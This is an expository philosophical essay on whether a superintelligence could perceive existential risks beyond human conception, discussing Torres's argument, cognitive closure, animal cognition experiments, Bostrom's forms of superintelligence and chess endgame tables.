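# Could a superintelligence perceive existential risks that humans cannot conceive?

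## The argument and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Researchers who study these risks mostly work from lists of dangers that people have already thought of, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. A small body of philosophical writing concerns dangers that nobody could add to such a list, because thinking of them would take concepts that human brains cannot form. This writing also expresses the hope that a superintelligence, a mind that far outperforms people in nearly every domain, might form those concepts and so notice dangers that people can never perceive.

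The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, stated the argument most directly in two short essays for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank with roots in transhumanism (the movement that favours using technology to enhance human beings). *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation* (2015) sorts unknown dangers by why people don't know about them. *A New Doomsday Argument* (2016) gives the reasoning more briefly and brings in superintelligence near the end.

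The idea is older than both essays. In *Transhumanism and Philosophy*, Torres (2014) proposed that a superintelligence might have concepts we cannot grasp, but presented this as a way to make progress on questions such as causation and consciousness and did not mention danger. *Risk Mysterianism and Cognitive Boosters* appeared in the *Journal of Futures Studies* in 2010 under the name Philippe Verdoux, and Torres's curriculum vitae lists the paper as Torres's own. Philosophers use "mysterianism" for the view that some problems are permanently beyond the human mind.

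### The premises

Neither essay has numbered steps, but the reasoning breaks down into six premises without much forcing.

1. Brains have mechanisms that generate concepts, and a concept is a mental representation of some aspect of the world.
2. A mind that cannot generate the concept of a thing cannot represent that thing, and so cannot know anything about it.
3. Other animals have gaps of this kind. A chipmunk will never grasp what an electron is.
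4. Human brains are also products of evolution, so they probably have gaps too.
5. Some of what lies in the human gaps may be deadly to us.
6. A mind with different concept-forming mechanisms could represent some of what lies in the human gaps.

If all six hold, a superintelligence might see existential risks that humans cannot conceive.

The 2016 essay needs "concept" to mean whatever mental representation a mind requires in order to think about some aspect of the world at all. The 2015 essay uses the word more narrowly. In it, Torres gives the fourth and eleventh spatial dimensions as examples of things that even the best physicists cannot comprehend, and adds, "We grasp such ideas mathematically, not conceptually." But a physicist who calculates correctly with eleven dimensions is thinking about them. She has representational access, the ability to build and use a correct description of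 something, but lacks imaginative understanding, an intuitive grasp of what the description says. Representational access is what matters for avoiding disaster. People who could calculate that an experiment would destroy the Earth would know enough to cancel it, even if none of them could picture how it would happen. So the premise that a missing concept rules out all knowledge is convincing only where representational access is missing, and physicists have that access in the example of the extra dimensions.

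Torres writes in the 2016 essay that some features of the world are "no doubt" unknowable to us. The 2015 essay says "Who knows" about how many concepts are out of our reach, then suggests "perhaps an infinite number". This view draws on the idea of cognitive closure, which the philosopher Colin McGinn has applied to many of the classic problems of philosophy. As Philosophy Now's *The Future of Philosophy is CYBORG* summarises his view, we lack the mental machinery to generate the concepts that would solve them.

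In 2014, Torres distinguished between being unable to answer a question and being unable even to ask it. People who ask what consciousness is and make no progress may be in the first condition. A dog is in the second with respect to quarks, and does not know that it is missing anything. The argument about existential risk depends almost entirely on the second condition, because people who could ask the question would at least have an anomaly to worry about, such as a measurement that no theory explains, and could add it to a list of possible risks.

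Torres supports the premise that some of the gaps hide something deadly mainly with a challenge: "I see no reason for thinking that there aren't risks" beyond human knowability. A reader can accept this without having any reason to think such risks exist. It also matters whether the cause or the outcome is supposed to be inconceivable. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) describes an existential threat as anything that could cause human extinction or the irreversible decline of civilization. People can conceive of extinction whatever its cause, so in that case only the cause could be inconceivable. With the loss of future potential, the outcome could be inconceivable too, because people might lose something whose value they have no concept for. The two essays discuss only annihilation, the simpler case.

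The last premise is that another kind of mind could understand some of what we cannot. Torres argued for this in 2014 by saying that the line between solvable and unsolvable problems falls in a different place for each kind of mind. That is a sound reason to expect a superintelligence's limits to differ from ours, but it does not show that the machine could solve everything we can and more. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), offers some independent support. He argues that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, and that possible brains or artificial systems could escape some or all of the constraints on ours. He infers that such systems could very likely learn, reason and solve problems much better than people can, which may or may not include having concepts that people could never have. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to what Torres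 needs by suggesting that AI could construct theories that begin outside our conceptual vocabulary, but it too presents this only as a possibility.

### A possibility or a fact

The weak version of the conclusion is that, for all anyone knows, there are dangers that a superintelligence could conceive and humans cannot. It is easily confused with the strong version, which is that such dangers exist and a superintelligence would perceive them.

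A little notation shows how far apart these are. Let *H* be everything that human minds can represent, *M* everything that the machine can represent, and *D* the real dangers to humanity's survival. The dangers in question are the members of

(*D* ∩ *M*) \ *H*,

that is, the dangers within the machine's reach and outside ours. The strong conclusion requires this set to have at least one member. Suppose that humans do have conceptual gaps. Then something lies outside *H*, but it could be perfectly harmless, a fact about prime numbers or about the inside of a neutron star. Suppose also that the machine can represent some things that humans cannot. Then *M* extends beyond *H*, but perhaps not in the direction where the danger is. A reader who commented beneath the 2016 essay saw this second problem at once: some things might be beyond the grasp of any mind, and dangerous all the same.

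The weak conclusion still holds, because it requires only that nobody can show the set is empty, which is the case. But it has little value by itself, since there are many things nobody can rule out.

Torres mostly claims only that we "could" be surrounded by risks we cannot conceive, and that a superintelligence "could potentially see" them. But Torres also holds that people should raise their estimates of the probability of annihilation, whatever those estimates are now. The mere possibility of such risks does not justify that. Torres would need a separate reason to think that such risks exist and that some are likely.

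### Three ways of not knowing

In the 2015 essay, Torres playfully uses "monsters" to mean dangers that people do not know they do not know about. Torres divides them by whether anybody could have known about them.

Mr. Earle lives in Florida and pays no attention to the news. Meteorologists have predicted a hurricane for August 1, but he goes for a drive that day and meets 130 mph winds, torrential rain and flash floods. Torres calls the hurricane a person-relative unknown because Earle didn't know it was coming, but anyone who had listened to a forecast did.

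Early motorists were ignorant in a different way. At the end of the nineteenth century, horse manure covered city streets, and many people welcomed the car as a solution to this environmental problem. They could not have known how its carbon dioxide would affect the climate, because the theory that connects the two did not exist yet. Torres calls such an unknown knowledge-relative, meaning that nobody can know it in practice at the time, but people can know it in principle and later do. This learning can be slow. According to Torres, scientists found a warming trend in the temperature records in the 1930s, yet until the mid-1960s geoscientists believed that climate could change only over thousands of years.

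A mind-relative unknown is one that humans could never know, however far their science advanced, because they cannot form the concepts it requires. Torres illustrates this with the Large Hadron Collider, the giant particle accelerator near Geneva. Suppose one of its experiments is dangerous, but only Theory X would reveal the danger. Physicists will run the experiment in six years and won't have Theory X for ten. This danger is knowledge-relative, and faster science would remove it, because physicists who had Theory X within five years would cancel the experiment. Now suppose that only Theory Z would reveal the danger, and that it requires concepts A, B and C, which no human brain can generate. Faster human science would not help in this situation, and Torres sees this as a case for creating a superintelligence.

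The distinction is clear in theory but very hard to apply. A physicist who lacks a theory cannot tell whether the missing theory is like Theory X or Theory Z. Nor can anyone give a confirmed example of a danger that is mind-relative for humans, since describing one properly would show that it was not mind-relative. Every hidden danger that people later uncovered, including global warming, was by definition knowledge-relative. Past surprises are therefore good evidence that we overlook dangers, but much weaker evidence about whether there are dangers we could never find.

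A wider term, "unconceived danger", covers any danger that nobody has thought of, whether or not humans could think of it. Most of the monsters in the 2015 essay are unconceived dangers that humans could think of, such as side effects of powerful technologies, weapons that nobody has invented yet, and rare natural events. Some are combinations of familiar catastrophes. Torres imagines extreme species loss that would kill one billion people and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan that would kill two billion. Together they push the global ecosystem past a threshold and kill six billion people instead of three billion. The interaction may be very hard to foresee, but it involves only concepts that people already have.

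### Which kind of superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes it, a superintelligence must think far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, briefly describes.

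Speed superintelligence is a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom gives the example of a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, as in a company or a scientific community, but on a far larger scale than any present organisation. It does best on tasks that can be split into parts. Quality superintelligence is better in kind than human intelligence, so it can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, however many work on them and however long they take. Bostrom's examples include congenital amusia, a condition in which people cannot recognise a simple tune although the rest of their cognition works normally. They lack a particular piece of neural circuitry, and more general brainpower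 would not supply it. There may be other talents that all humans lack in the same way.

Torres's argument requires quality superintelligence. If a human mind's mechanisms cannot generate concepts A, B and C, then running it a million times faster or connecting a million such minds will not generate them either. In 2014, Torres distinguished "strong" superintelligence, which differs from us in quality, from "weak" superintelligence, which differs in quantity. A weak superintelligence might remember every fact and theory that humanity has recorded and see how they fit together, but it would have no new kinds of thoughts. That would be enough for the doubled catastrophe of species loss and nuclear war, but not for Theory Z.

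Some quantitative differences between minds may amount to qualitative ones. Human working memory holds about four or five items at once, and Bostrom suggests that a mind with a much larger working memory could immediately grasp relationships that people can only work out slowly by calculation. If human concepts are limited mostly by the size of our minds, a larger mind of roughly the same design might overcome those limits.

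Bostrom also distinguishes between direct and indirect reach. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach because they are good at different problems, but they have the same indirect reach because any of them could in time build the others. A merely fast machine that could never form concept A might still design a successor that could.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise the more basic objection that no single scale runs from less to more intelligent. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to surprising errors even where it excels. If they are right, the definition of superintelligence fits Torres's argument rather loosely. A machine could have the one concept that matters without surpassing humans across the board, or could surpass them in virtually all domains of interest and still lack that concept. The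 phrase "of interest" adds to the problem, because the domains that interest people are ones they can think about, and nobody could test a machine in the others.

### From a danger to a rescue

Suppose that a quality superintelligence does exist. Before it helps anyone, the following must all come true.

1. A danger that humans cannot conceive exists.
2. The machine has the concepts that this danger requires.
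3. The machine detects the danger, with evidence as well as concepts.
4. It conveys a warning that people can use.
5. People act on the warning, in time and in a way that works.

The chance of a rescue is the product of five probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each step had a 90% chance, the chance of a rescue would be about 59%, and if each had a 50% chance, it would be about 3%. Nobody has figures for the real steps, but the chance of a rescue could be low even if one or two of them were very likely. Fewer steps would be needed if people had already given the machine the power to act by itself, since it could deal with the danger without a warning or a human decision, but this would require far more trust than relying on its forecast.

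Torres's premises concern whether the danger exists and whether the machine has the concepts to understand it. They do not address whether the machine could detect it. Astronomers understood what an asteroid was long before they could find most of the ones that pass near the Earth. Torres also makes the problem of warning humans harder. In the 2015 essay, Torres suggests that the collider might have side effects that we could not fathom "even if God himself were to climb out of the sky" and explain them with perfect clarity. If so, a machine's explanation would fare no better, and its warning would have to persuade people who do not understand what it is about. The example of Theory X also does not address how humans would decide whether to act on such a warning. The physicists in that example learn of the danger and halt the experiment, but they can read and check the theory themselves,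 whereas with Theory Z they would have only the machine's word.

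## Animals and the dangers they cannot grasp

Nobody can describe a danger that humans cannot conceive, so writers on the subject use examples of dangers that animals cannot conceive. In the 2015 essay, Torres imagines a dog wandering through Hiroshima in August 1945, about to die in the first atomic attack. The dog could not have anticipated the explosion because dogs cannot understand what a nuclear weapon is. Torres suggests that perhaps "we are this dog" and face dangers that our own brains cannot conceive.

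The chipmunk in the 2016 essay, which will never grasp what an electron is, also faces dangers it does not comprehend. Torres's list includes asteroid impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (brief, extremely powerful flashes of radiation from distant stars). The chipmunk is also unaware that there is anything it fails to comprehend.

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, imagines that ants have got humans to work for them, and presents the humans' memoirs. In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, which are services an ant can appreciate. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't know what to do, because their duties never led them to study disease. In another, the humans know that a fungus is causing the disease, but they may take only actions that ants would recognise. They steer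 infected ants away from the colony but never develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In a third, the humans breed anteaters on vast farms for the satisfaction of killing them beside the ant colonies, and the ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

Conitzer is writing about how people could instruct a superintelligence, but his story about ants extends Torres's animal examples by including a second mind that could remove the danger. The ants' narrow concepts hinder their rescue. With the anteater farms, the second mind also creates the danger. Similarly, the Hiroshima bomb was made by minds with concepts that dogs lack. A gamma-ray burst, however, would arrive whether or not anybody understood it.

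### Why the dog did not run

An animal may miss a danger because it has no sense organ for it, has no experience of it, or cannot represent its cause. Only the third reason matters to Torres's argument, but the Hiroshima example involves all three.

The dog might have heard an aircraft, but no dog can sense what an aircraft is carrying or feel the gamma rays and neutrons from a nuclear explosion. Humans cannot feel them either, but they detect radiation with instruments such as Geiger counters, so people can know about some things they cannot sense.

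Experience would not have helped the dog much, because the only earlier atomic explosion was a test in New Mexico three weeks before. A dog that had lived through ordinary air raids might have learned to hide at the sound of engines without knowing what explosives are. But animals can learn this way only if they survive, so they cannot learn to avoid a danger that kills every member of their species the first time it appears.

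Inexperience alone can do great damage when prey animals meet an unfamiliar predator. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the native forest birds, which had evolved without a predator like it. Where enough prey survive, they can quickly learn to recognize the danger. Moose near Yellowstone had lived for decades without wolves, and when wolves returned, mothers that lost calves to them became highly sensitive to wolf howls within a single generation. The moose only had to connect the howls with the loss of a calf, which they could do without a theory of predators.

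The dog could not represent nuclear fission, the cause of its death, but the people around it could have, and they died too. The United States had kept the bomb secret, so for the city's inhabitants it was what Torres calls a person-relative unknown. A physicist who understood fission perfectly would have died in the same street unless she also knew about the planned attack, so giving the dog her concepts alone would not have saved it. Conitzer's ants are a better example of a deadly conceptual gap, because understanding infection, and being free to act on that understanding, would save a colony that would otherwise collapse.

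### Apes, tools and hidden causes

Chipmunks clearly don't understand electrons, but it is harder to say whether this is one gap among many or part of a more general inability. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that the inability is general. They say that animals learn a great deal about relations they can perceive, but only humans explain what they perceive by unobservable causes, such as gravity or another creature's beliefs. If they are right, animals lack all concepts of unobservable causes, including electrons.

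Some of their best evidence comes from the trap tube. A piece of food lies inside a transparent tube, and the animal has to get it out with a stick. In the middle of the tube is a hole with a small cup beneath it, and food that passes over the hole drops out of reach. Once an animal has learned to move the food away from the hole, the experimenters can turn the tube over. The hole is now on top, where it catches nothing, and an animal that knows why the hole mattered should ignore it. Other versions change the tool movements or the appearance of the tube. Penn and colleagues report these results:

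| Animals | How many solved the first task | What happened when the task changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 capuchin monkeys | 1, after about 90 trials | It kept avoiding the hole when the hole was on top |
| 7 chimpanzees | 3, as adults | None distinguished the harmless hole from the trap |
| 10 great apes, free to pull or push | 3, by pulling, after 44 trials on average | All 3 failed when they could only push |
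| 8 rooks, with one working trap and one dummy | 7, rapidly | 1 of the 7 succeeded without the familiar visual cues, and none did in a follow-up |

Children solve the basic task at age three after only a few trials. The upside-down tube is weaker evidence than it looks, because a monkey loses nothing by avoiding a harmless hole. Tests in which the wrong choice loses the food avoid this problem. *A skeptic's progress*, a review of an earlier book by Povinelli, describes one such test, in which chimpanzees chose between a rigid rake, which they had used many times, and a rake with floppy arms. Over eight trials, they picked the floppy rake as often as the rigid one.

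Povinelli and his colleagues later concluded that chimpanzees have no concept of weight, although it affects everything they lift. Their book, *World without Weight*, reports more than thirty experiments. The philosopher Cameron Buckner is less sure in his review of the experiments, *In Search of Balance*. The seven chimpanzees could learn to sort objects by how hard they were to lift. On one task some needed 390 trials and others as many as 1,562, and one had still not mastered it after 2,422. They also adjusted their force to an object's size before picking it up. But when they had to choose the "light" or "heavy" bin before lifting, their performance fell to chance, although three of them later managed it by using colour.

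In another experiment, the chimpanzees watched three people struggle to move a heavy box across the floor, then chose which box to pull to get the food on top. On the first trial, all but one chose the heavy box, which a chimpanzee could not move alone. They appeared not to infer weight from the people's effort, but they had hooted and hollered throughout the demonstration, and Buckner wonders whether they thought the people were fighting over something valuable.

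It is similarly unclear whether chimpanzees understand weight. Daniel Hanus and Josep Call hid food in one of two cups on a balance beam, and on the first trial their chimpanzees reliably explored the cup that sank. When an experimenter pushed a cup down by hand, the animals showed no preference, which suggests that they connected the sinking with the food's weight. Povinelli thought they were looking for food below the place where somebody had let go of it. He put a lead weight in one cup and a grape in the other, and his chimpanzees kept choosing the sinking cup through sixteen trials, although it never held the grape. But they had never before had a trial with two full cups and could not see that both were full, as Buckner points out, so a chimpanzee that understood weight might have made the same mistake.

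Seven chimpanzees are also a small sample for a claim about nearly every animal. Povinelli's grew up together in a research centre without adult chimpanzees, and chimpanzees elsewhere have passed some of the tests they failed. Hallinan and Kuhlmeier (2008) noted that human infants have many of the same shortcomings, so anyone who had studied only children under two would find no break between humans and other animals. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) raises the possibility that the right early experiences would bring out more advanced reasoning in animals. These two objections matter for Torres because they separate a concept an animal has not formed from one it could never form, and researchers can have trouble telling the two apart even after testing a chimpanzee for years.

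Buckner also questions whether an animal must have either the complete concept or none of it. People would not always pass such a strict test. He cites a study in which even high-scoring undergraduates judged algebra problems differently when the spacing between the symbols changed, although the spacing did not affect the correct answer. Perhaps chimpanzees understand some parts of what people mean by weight, but fewer than people do.

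Later studies found more successes but didn't settle the argument. Chimpanzees did better on trap problems when they could use a finger instead of a stick, but Penn (2011) replied that this success "doesn't transfer" to other tasks. Taylor (2020), in *Folks physics for crows?*, reviewed growing evidence that New Caledonian crows, which are skilled tool users, cannot reason about unobservable causes either.

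Povinelli (2020) argues in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* that no experiment of the usual kind could show an animal reasoning about hidden causes, because reasoning about what it perceives would always be enough to solve the task. In his example, four New Caledonian crows had learned to collapse a platform with their beaks to get a worm. When they could no longer reach the platform, two of them dropped stones on it. Those two may have understood that a stone exerts a force, or they may only have known that contact makes the platform collapse. Povinelli and Henley (2020) reached the same conclusion about their own study of chimpanzees pulling ropes, because perceptual reasoning would have explained any result.

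On this view, an animal's success on a task cannot show that it has the concept. Povinelli still thinks repeated failure on tasks that look different but share a hidden cause might show that the animal lacks it, though he accepts that the strength of such evidence is debatable. The failures suggest that apes and birds miss something children pick up easily, but it remains unsettled whether the difference is one of kind rather than degree.

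The way the animals fail is more useful for thinking about unseen danger. The successful capuchin had a rule that got it the food, but the rule left out the reason it worked, and no result in the original task would have revealed the gap. A human theory could likewise have been right in every case so far and still leave out a cause that makes no difference until the first disaster.

### From the chipmunk to us

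Torres asks why humans should be any different from the chipmunk. This is a persuasive argument that our minds have limits. All the other brains we know have limits, and ours came from the same evolutionary process, which favours brains that help animals survive and reproduce, whether or not they can understand everything. But the argument doesn't show where human limits lie or whether anything deadly is beyond them. Philosophers who defend cognitive closure need further arguments to show that humans can never grasp some concepts.

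The experiments also make the step from animals to humans less secure. If Penn and colleagues are right, only humans can think "something I can't observe is causing this". That ability extends beyond gravity and electrons to causes people have not yet identified, which they can name and investigate by looking for their effects. So if the theory that best supports Torres's picture of animals is correct, people have the ability most useful for finding hidden dangers. If the critics are right that the difference is one of degree, humans resemble chipmunks more closely, but training and experience might then change the limits of both.

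People have the general idea of an unknown danger, as Torres's essays show. Torres describes the chipmunk as ignorant of its ignorance, but a person who worries about inconceivable risks knows she could be missing something. She can assign some probability to there being a danger that is not on our list. This may not help her much, because she still doesn't know what to look for, and if the danger produces no anomaly before it strikes, she has nothing to investigate.

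How far asking, writing and calculating can extend what we understand depends partly on where human reasoning comes from. Gentner and Christie (2008) think that people are born with a capacity for thinking about relations, and that this capacity and symbol systems such as language strengthen each other. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether external symbol systems produce the gap between humans and other animals. On such a view, what a person can understand is not fixed at birth. Someone with modern mathematical notation can work on problems that someone with the same brain but no notation could not state. Penn and colleagues disagree because they think that language or culture alone cannot explain the difference between humans and other animals. If brain design matters that much, it is easier to believe that a mind of another design could surpass us as we have surpassed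 apes.

Conitzer considers whether language, culture and help from AI will let human understanding extend ever further. Because humans appeared so recently, he finds this more plausible than the idea that evolution has already brought us near the top. But he sees no way to be confident that we can learn everything significant. His evidence is that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics after a century. This shows a limit on imaginative understanding, but it is weak evidence of a limit on representational access. Physicists use quantum mechanics to make correct calculations every day, whereas an ant cannot do the equivalent with the theory of infectious disease.

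Conitzer chose ants because humans cannot give a direct example of an option that humans could not have dreamed of. They also cannot give an example of a danger they cannot conceive of, which makes Torres's claim very hard to test. People can refer to "whatever Theory Z would reveal", but they still would not know what to fear. The lack of examples is not evidence on either side, because there would be none whether or not such dangers existed.

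Humans could get indirect evidence of their own conceptual limits. They can find an ape's limits because they understand the trap tube and can watch the ape fail. A similar test of humans would have to be set by something with a wider range of concepts. Suppose a machine kept making correct predictions from a theory that no person could learn to use, even after long instruction. That would be some reason to think the theory was beyond human understanding. It would not be proof, because still longer instruction might have worked, just as the chimpanzee that had not learned to sort its objects after 2,422 trials might have needed only a few hundred more.

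## Whether some concepts are beyond human reach

A long record of failure at a problem cannot prove that the answer is beyond a mind's reach. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn admits this about the problem of how a brain produces consciousness, calling the many failed attempts to solve it "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He therefore bases his argument on how minds form concepts, and Torres's discussion of cognitive closure goes back to that argument.

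### What closure means

For McGinn, a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property P if and only if its procedures for forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of P", and closed to a theory T if and only if they cannot extend to an understanding of T.

The definition concerns types of mind, so one person's trouble with algebra is not closure. Closure also varies by type, so something closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and something closed to a monkey may be open to us.

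*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets out three conditions for cognitive closure, the strict sense in which something is beyond human reach. First, the obstacle must lie in the thinker. Our inability to observe anything past the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because any observer in our place would have the same limit, and neither does our inability to predict a truly random event, because even a perfect mind could not do so. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, which rules out a mere shortage of time, interest or resources. Third, it must be complete, so that people cannot reach a true theory by any route.

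The condition about the thinker suits Torres's purpose because a superintelligence would be no better than we are at foreseeing a danger that lay beyond the visible universe or depended on pure chance.

McGinn also insists that a property can be closed to a mind and still be real. The invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum are as real as the visible parts, whether or not some creature can form a concept of them. Torres's argument depends on this too, because an inconceivable danger must be able to kill people who cannot conceive of it. Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, agrees that if the world does not depend on our minds, some of its features may be closed to us. But he points out that this doesn't show whether any are, or which ones.

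McGinn illustrates closure with a mind of the kind that the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought humans had. All its ideas are copies of things it has perceived, so it can never form the idea of an atom. It could still notice events that only atoms explain, and if it were intelligent, those events would permanently puzzle it. McGinn suggests that dogs and monkeys may have such minds, which is close to what Penn and colleagues later concluded from their experiments.

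John Locke, writing in the seventeenth century, believed that our ideas of matter depend so closely on perception that the true science of matter is forever beyond us. McGinn accepts that Locke now appears to have been wrong. This is an awkward precedent for the view that some concepts are beyond human reach, because Locke drew what looked like a sensible conclusion from his theory of where ideas come from.

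McGinn's candidate for closure is the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He argues that we cannot find it by introspection, because we observe our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He argues that we cannot find it by examining the brain either, because we perceive only things laid out in space, and nothing spatial seems able to explain an experience. Demircioğlu objects that the missing property would then have to be non-spatial. McGinn promised a perfectly natural explanation, but a non-spatial basis for the mind is what makes Descartes's dualism non-natural. Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn's evidence is mostly a feeling of bewilderment, and people may have a theory and still feel bewildered by it.

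Even philosophers who accept that some things could be beyond human understanding disagree about the best-developed example. In a book on the general idea, McGinn (1993) claimed only that it may be true and that much would make sense if it were.

### Why any mind might have limits

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which humans have not solved but could, from mysteries, which they could never solve. Torres makes the same distinction but calls the first group puzzles. Chomsky thinks that science depends on a "science-forming faculty", a particular set of mental abilities, and that anyone who accepts modern biology must accept that this faculty has limits.

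*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) collects the arguments for this kind of pessimism and then attacks them. One comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection does not favor abilities our ancestors had no use for, such as understanding the universe at large. Other writers argue that evolution should have made our brains fairly good at understanding the world, because survival depended on it.

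Neither argument settles much. Our ancestors did not need to understand natural selection, yet humans discovered it. But the optimistic argument is especially weak for existential risk. Selection can favour an ability to foresee a danger only if the danger comes often enough to matter and leaves survivors. Humans have never gone extinct, so evolution cannot have directly prepared us to understand what could cause our extinction. If we can understand those causes, abilities that evolved for other purposes happen to be sufficient.

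In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any finite thinking system, evolved or not, has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent. He concluded that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think", and he dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as incoherent.

In one mathematical sense, he must be right. Every description in English is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle put all possible descriptions in a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no numbered list can contain every set of whole numbers. Some sets of whole numbers therefore have no description in English, and adding new words wouldn't help as long as every description stayed finite. But a computer that stores its data as finite strings of ones and zeros has the same limit. The proof therefore gives no reason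 to expect a machine to do better, and the indescribable sets pose no known danger to people.

Fodor's argument raises the same problem for Torres. If every mind is bounded, a superintelligence is too, and it may also be unable to conceive of a danger that we can't.

Fodor also assumed that the concepts available to a person depend on what is built into them. But people often acquire concepts from others. Most of us can think about quarks because physicists do, and we rely on them to say what a quark is. If people can borrow concepts from experts or instruments, the structure of their own brains may restrict them much less than Fodor supposed. Borrowing requires that someone or something already has the concept, so it doesn't help with a concept that no human expert has.

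### Questions that nobody can ask

In an essay for The Conversation, Boudry recalls a public debate in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the comparison between humans and other animals fails because other animals cannot even understand the questions. A dog, for example, will never wonder whether there is a largest prime number. People can use language to ask one another a question, notice that it was badly put, and try a better one. Dennett later wrote that framing a supposedly unanswerable question starts the process that may answer it.

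This is a good objection to McGinn's claim about consciousness, because McGinn thinks people can recognise the problem but never solve it. But it does not rule out things that people can't even ask about. McGinn took up that possibility in a later blog post, *Interrogative Closure*. He notes that humans can ask infinitely many questions, but this does not mean they can ask every question, just as an infinite set of even numbers contains no odd ones. Some questions may require concepts that we lack.

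McGinn distinguishes two degrees of interrogative closure. In the extreme form, a mind cannot ask the question at all. In the moderate form, it can ask a clumsy question close to the right one, for instance one that rests on a false assumption, as when a child asks why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday. He thinks our question about how the mind "depends on" the brain may be clumsy too. The word "depends" comes from other subjects, and we may have no concept for the real relation.

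Torres's chipmunk suffers from extreme closure. Humans rarely have this problem with dangers, because a physicist who has no idea of Theory Z can still ask whether an experiment could kill everyone. Extreme closure would be more likely if the danger came from something she could not single out, such as a feature of ordinary life that nobody has noticed or named.

Boudry replies that we can say nothing about unknowns of this kind, and that it is arrogant to assume some will stay unknown forever. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know that permanent unknowns exist. But he accepts that we can never rule them out, so this part of the disagreement is about how likely they are.

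### Having a theory without understanding it

Boudry and colleagues base most of their argument on the distinction between representational access and imaginative understanding. They think McGinn and Chomsky conflate the two by treating a theory that nobody can grasp intuitively as one that nobody can have.

One of their examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one the way we picture a cube, but we can still learn true things about it with a little arithmetic. A corner of a square needs two coordinates, each of them 0 or 1, so a square has 2² = 4 corners. A cube needs three coordinates and has 2³ = 8 corners. A tesseract needs four and has 2⁴ = 16. An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one coordinate, so each of the 16 corners lies on four edges. Since each edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

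Vlerick and Boudry point out that access and understanding can come apart in both directions, which gives four possible situations. Applied to dangers, they look like this:

| | People can grasp the theory they have | People cannot grasp the true theory |
|---|---|---|
| **People have access to the truth** | They know about the danger and why it arises, as with asteroids | They can calculate the danger, but its cause baffles them |
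| **People lack access to the truth** | They have a clear but false theory, and may feel safe | They have no true theory, and could not follow it if somebody gave it to them |

Research on inconceivable dangers should cover clear but false theories more than it does. People who are baffled at least know that they don't understand. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, is intelligible but wrong, and someone who relied on an equally intelligible but false theory of a dangerous experiment would see no reason to hesitate.

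Physicists use quantum mechanics every day without a good intuitive grasp of it. The theory describes a physical state by complex numbers, from which physicists calculate probabilities, and nothing in everyday life behaves like that. Physicists do not agree on a single true picture of a quantum state. They can describe the same state as a vector in an abstract space or by a Wigner function, which resembles a probability distribution except that some of its values may be negative. Both descriptions give the same predictions.

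Boudry and colleagues add that experts gain some feel for the theory. A beginner has to trust the mathematics, but an experienced physicist can often tell that an answer is wrong before calculating the right one. So even the limits of imaginative understanding may not be fixed. Ideas that once seemed absurd, such as a moving Earth or deadly creatures too small to see, now seem ordinary.

### Chess endings

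Chess is a clearer example than quantum mechanics because people invented all its rules. When only a few pieces remain, a computer can work out the result of every possible position by working backwards from checkmate.

The program begins with every position in which the losing side is checkmated. It then finds every position from which the winning side can move into one of these, and marks it as a win in one. Next, it finds the positions in which all of the defender's moves lead to a win in one. Any position from which the winning side can move into one of those is a win in two. The program repeats this until it finds no new wins.

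More formally, let *d*(*p*) be the number of moves that the winning side needs from position *p* if both sides play as well as possible. Checkmate has *d* = 0. For the other winning positions,

*d*(*p*) = 1 + min *d*(*q*), when the winning side is to move, and

*d*(*p*) = max *d*(*q*), when the defender is to move,

where *q* ranges over the positions that one legal move can reach. The winning side picks the quickest route, and the defender picks the slowest.

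Programmers have built complete tables in this way for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In some of these positions the fastest forced win takes more than five hundred moves. A strong player can check any single step by looking up the position that each legal move leads to and confirming that the recommended move leaves the fewest moves to the win. But for long stretches she cannot see any plan, and if a student asks why the knight retreats on move 200, she may only be able to answer that every other move takes longer.

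The tables have also corrected human theory. Experts long believed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops in one well-known type of position. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated that the bishops win, although it can take up to 66 moves. People already had the concepts they needed (bishop, knight, checkmate) but had still reached the wrong answer. Later, the grandmaster John Nunn studied such tables and found rules that players could remember and use in some endings, so people came to understand part of what had at first baffled them.

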